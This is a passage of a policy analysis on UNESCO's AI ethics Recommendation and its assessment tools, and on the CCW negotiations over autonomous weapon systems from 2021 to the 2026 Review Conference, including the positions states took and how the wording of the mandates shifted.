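Paragraph 49 committed UNESCO to producing two tools, both of which it released in 2023. One, a voluntary readiness assessment, examines how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, looking at areas such as its laws, education, economy and infrastructure. UNESCO says the assessment is needed because governments differ widely in their capacity to regulate, and argues that self-regulation by the industry is insufficient.

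Chile was among the first to finish. UNESCO worked for a year with the Chilean government and a consultancy, and the resulting report advised on updating the national AI policy and on setting up institutions to govern AI. When it published that report, UNESCO was working with more than fifty countries. Others have finished since:

- Bangladesh's report dates from November 2025, according to UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025).
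- India's came out in February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi, as described in CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*.
- El Salvador's is the subject of Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*.

These reports show that governments are willing to take part, but not that they have changed their conduct. Governments also help produce the findings about themselves. India's technology ministry and UNESCO jointly launched the report on India, and El Salvador's national AI agency cooperated on the report that presents the country as a regional leader. Officials can use this process to get a frank diagnosis or good publicity.

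Chile offers the best evidence that the Recommendation has affected law. In May 2024, after its assessment, the government published an updated AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. This timing is consistent with UNESCO having influenced the bill. But the bill sorts AI systems into risk categories, much as the EU's AI Act does, so the EU probably had more influence on its design.

UNESCO's second tool, for ethical impact assessment, is a set of questions aimed mainly at public bodies buying AI systems. An official can use it to check a product against the Recommendation's principles before signing a contract. Buyers can skip the questions, so the tool falls short of paragraph 53, which calls for governments to put such a procedure into regulation.

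UNESCO's members must also report what they have done about the Recommendation, and Azoulay promised at its launch that UNESCO would ask for regular reports. The index that governments deleted in 2021 would have helped by letting outsiders compare countries' records.

#### The return and second departure of the United States

In July 2021, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a conference, "We can't let China write the rules around AI," the South China Morning Post reported. Governments had settled the text of UNESCO's Recommendation a few weeks earlier, when China was a member and the United States had no vote.

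The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023. Members approved its return by 132 votes to 10, with China voting against (Wong, *China warns against confrontation and division US regains Unesco seat*). In July 2025 the Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal, and under UNESCO's constitution the United States will leave on 31 December 2026. After that it will not have to report on the Recommendation and will have no vote on revisions to it.

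## The autonomous weapons talks and the December 2021 Review Conference

UNESCO's members could agree on their text partly because it was not binding. The CCW's expert group had the harder task of deciding by December 2021 whether governments needed new law on autonomous weapon systems. The group met in Geneva for 20 days between August and December, more than in any earlier year.

Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the Stockholm institute's chapter on 2021, reconstructs the sessions from recordings and states' papers. The chair, Ambassador Marc Pecsteen of Belgium, merged the states' proposals into one paper and kept revising it until December. He hoped to turn it into recommendations for the Review Conference.

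In 2021, Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay formed a new alliance and began making joint proposals. Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Palestine later joined them, and by December they were known as the Group of 13.

### The disputes in the expert group

| Question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Should the group deal only with "lethal" systems? | India, Israel, Russia | Most states, including Austria, Portugal and Switzerland |
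| Is "human control" the right standard? | Most states | Canada, Israel, United States and others |
| Does humanitarian law require human judgement in an attack? | Austria, Brazil, the ICRC | France, Japan, Russia, United States |
| Should new limits stop these weapons from targeting people? | Argentina, Palestine, Philippines, the ICRC | France, Netherlands, Switzerland |
| Should the recommendations mention biased algorithms? | Austria, Brazil, Chile, Mexico, the Group of 13 | Russia, United States |

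The group still had no agreed description of the weapons. Pecsteen, drawing on a French and German proposal, suggested separating fully autonomous systems, which states would prohibit, from partially autonomous ones, which they would regulate. Several delegations doubted that anyone could draw that line. A ship's defensive gun, for instance, may choose its own targets, but it fires at incoming missiles at sea, and the same software would be far more dangerous in a city street. Most delegations, including the United States, Austria, Ireland and South Korea, came to prefer rules based on how a weapon is used.

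The disputed term "human control" suggests that a person can supervise the weapon and stop it. "Judgement" is easier to satisfy, since a commander exercises it by deciding to launch. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons already required "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the weaker term would have let the United States keep its policy unchanged.

Austria, Brazil and the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that humanitarian law requires value judgements, such as whether civilian deaths would be excessive, that no one can delegate to a machine. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that machines might carry out some tasks more lawfully than people do. The treaties leave room for both readings. The First Additional Protocol of 1977, which the United States has not ratified, places the duty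 to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This plainly refers to people, but the protocol does not specify how long before the strike they may make their last decision.

The ICRC also wanted to confine these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would rule out houses, which are lawful targets only while soldiers are using them, and a sensor may not detect when the soldiers leave. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland questioned whether such limits were legally workable, presumably because the law of war already permits attacks on enemy soldiers. The Netherlands and Switzerland raised these doubts even though they wanted stronger rules in general.

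Delegations disagreed even on the less contentious subjects. All of them accepted that states should check new weapons for legality, but India regarded these reviews as a national matter and called the chair's paper too prescriptive. When the group considered compiling the existing rules in one document, Palestine and the Philippines worried that the document would make those rules look sufficient.

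### The case for a treaty

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC called for new, legally binding rules. It had followed the talks from the start, and governments treat it as an authority on humanitarian law, so its call considerably strengthened the position of treaty supporters.

The ICRC argues that the user of an autonomous weapon system does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. A soldier with a rifle picks a target and fires, but the user of an autonomous weapon only activates it, and it strikes later, when its sensors match something in the surroundings to a stored profile. A commander who cannot foresee the effects of an attack also cannot judge whether it would be lawful.

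The ICRC derived two prohibitions from this, on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and on using autonomous weapons against people. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and software may fail to detect this. The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets, how long and over what area they operate, and their use around civilians. People would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

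Under this two-tier approach, states would prohibit some autonomous weapon systems and regulate the rest. Bruun found growing support for the idea in 2021, including an apparent consensus that states should prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully. That was a small concession, since using such weapons is already illegal. The main disagreement was over which other weapons to prohibit. The ICRC and the first six members of the Group of 13 were among those who also wanted to prohibit systems that are inherently unpredictable or that lack "meaningful human control".

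Supporters of a treaty included the African Union's 55 members, the Non-Aligned Movement, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand. China had also called for a binding instrument, though its 2018 paper on the subject defined the weapons so narrowly that it excluded any system a person could still switch off. Supporters had a precedent in the CCW, whose parties agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war.

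### The case for a code of conduct and clarified law

The United States argued that autonomy could make war less harmful. A munition that recognises its target may miss less often than an unguided shell, and a machine can take risks that would otherwise fall to a soldier. A treaty written before anyone understood the technology might outlaw these improvements. Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the states that also warned against regulating too early.

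US diplomats put much of their effort in 2021 into a non-binding code of conduct. They have since argued, in a paper for the 2026 Review Conference, that a code would be practical because governments could apply it at once and revise it as technology and military practice changed. This account of the paper comes from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference's official documents.

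Civilian protection is a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but a weaker one against the ICRC's proposal, which would still let a navy shoot down missiles automatically or an army use autonomous munitions against tanks. The United States also could not show that the benefits would appear in practice. They depend on how carefully an army tests its weapons and where it uses them, both of which regulation would cover.

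### Russia's case for existing law

Russia held that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. This position has some merit, because the expert group had agreed that the law applies fully to autonomous weapons but, after seven years of talks, still could not agree on what those weapons were. Governments that legislate for an undefined technology may produce rules that are obsolete or that each state interprets to suit itself. Russia was willing to consider a non-binding manual or a compendium of existing rules.

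However, the 2021 sessions also produced the best evidence against the Russian position, because states that all accepted humanitarian law disagreed about whether it requires a human to make the judgements in an attack. A law that leaves this open may be adequate for weapons that a person fires, but it gives engineers very little guidance on designing autonomous ones.

### The failure of December 2021

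Pecsteen proposed a gradual approach. The Review Conference would adopt a political declaration recording what states agreed on and give the expert group a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding document, and Pecsteen encouraged delegations to accept this "constructive ambiguity".

The group's last session opened on 2 December. India, Turkey and the United States said the draft declaration went too far and should keep to wording states had already accepted, such as the 11 guiding principles of 2019. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland and Mexico answered that repeating the principles would ignore two years of work.

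Delegations also disagreed about the mandate. Several, including the African Group, wanted it to allow them to negotiate a binding treaty. The United States feared that even the word "instrument" suggested a treaty. Russia rejected the chair's proposal entirely and asked the conference to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

By 8 December, when the session ended, delegations had removed nearly all the substance from the report. The few remaining paragraphs contained no recommendation on a future mandate, and one recorded only that states had considered various proposals and "no consensus was reached". The material meant for the political declaration became a "Chairperson's summary" in an annex, which did not commit any state to anything.

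Ambassador Yann Hwang of France presided over the Review Conference, which met from 13 to 17 December. Pecsteen presented his group's report on the first day, and Russia was the first state to respond, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the Sixth CCW Review Conference*. Informal consultations then produced a compromise under which the expert group would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" related to the rules on these weapons. The mandate also mentioned the convention's existing protocols as an example to take into account, the closest it came to proposing new law. The parties gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022, although most delegations had wanted 15 or 20.

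Sixteen countries, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, South Africa and Switzerland, issued a rare joint complaint, saying that states should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

### Who was responsible

Bruun singles out Russia, whose opposition many delegations regarded as a significant obstacle. Campaigners also blamed the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

Both accounts are partly right, because these governments resisted different things. Russia, with some support from India, opposed even an ambiguous mandate. The United States said it wanted a mandate that did not prejudge the outcome, and it was promoting a document of its own, so it could probably have accepted a process towards an unspecified instrument. Without Russia's objection, the conference would probably have approved something close to Pecsteen's plan, but it would still not have opened treaty negotiations,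 which the United States and several other military powers did not want.

The evidence against the United Kingdom is the weakest. Its diplomats warned against early regulation and favoured clarifying existing law, but Bruun does not record them blocking a particular text in December. That isn't conclusive, because under the consensus rule a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another objects. The public record therefore probably understates how much opposition there was.

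### The votes and texts of 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the parties gave the expert group a more specific task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) quotes this mandate and was published by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project linked to the campaign for a treaty. The group's Dutch chair drafted the elements and revised the draft from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

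Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. In 2025, 156 states backed a text urging the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee went further and called on the parties to proceed to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained, 日本時事新聞 reports. The United States, the largest military power, had voted for the 2023 resolution. The resolutions put pressure on the CCW's parties but are not binding.

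The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report describes autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and excludes attacks in which a person decides the specific target and the timing. Under the report, states should limit the types of target, the duration and the area of an operation, and make it possible to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too readily. In 2021 Russia and the United States had called it premature to mention bias, so the talks had made some progress.

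The report lacks the prohibitions that would have made up the first tier. The ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles, and that the report omitted a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for one. The question of attacks on people also remained unresolved.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to consider very different proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the expert group to negotiate a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version due by the end of 2029. A third proposal called for a protocol by 2028. Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating binding rules, according to a news report that the Lausanne law professor Ziegler (2026) reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons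 end with minimal consensus*.

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without opening treaty negotiations. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's final document records that the parties could not even adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, but it does not name the states that objected.

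*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from the advocacy group Lex International, gives a more detailed account of the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and reportedly also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. Løvold advocates for the treaty and heard some of this second-hand, but his account is consistent with the mandate the parties adopted.

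The final wording can be set beside its predecessors:

| | December 2021 | November 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "consider proposals and elaborate" | "further consider and formulate" | "elaborate" |
| Product | "possible measures" | "a set of elements of an instrument" | "an instrument" |
| Decision rule | "by consensus" | "by consensus" | "by consensus" |
| Legal status | Not settled | "without prejudging its nature" | Open; the group will recommend whether to make it a binding protocol |
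| Time | Ten days in 2022 | Until the end of 2026 | Ten days a year, with a report in 2028 |

In 2021 the group could finish its work with a list of options, but it now has to draft a document. In 2026 the United States accepted the word "instrument", which had worried it five years earlier, but only with the legal status left open. The group must also consider whether humanitarian law needs further development, a question that Russia had regarded as closed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while acknowledging that others might view it less favourably. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

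The word "elaborate" is not especially weak, although campaigners have treated it as the main defeat of the night. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal to set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty five years later. But that committee knew it was writing a treaty and could vote if it failed to reach consensus. The expert group, which begins work on 1 March 2027, has no assurance that it is writing a treaty and cannot resort to a vote, so any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a recommendation that the result should be binding.
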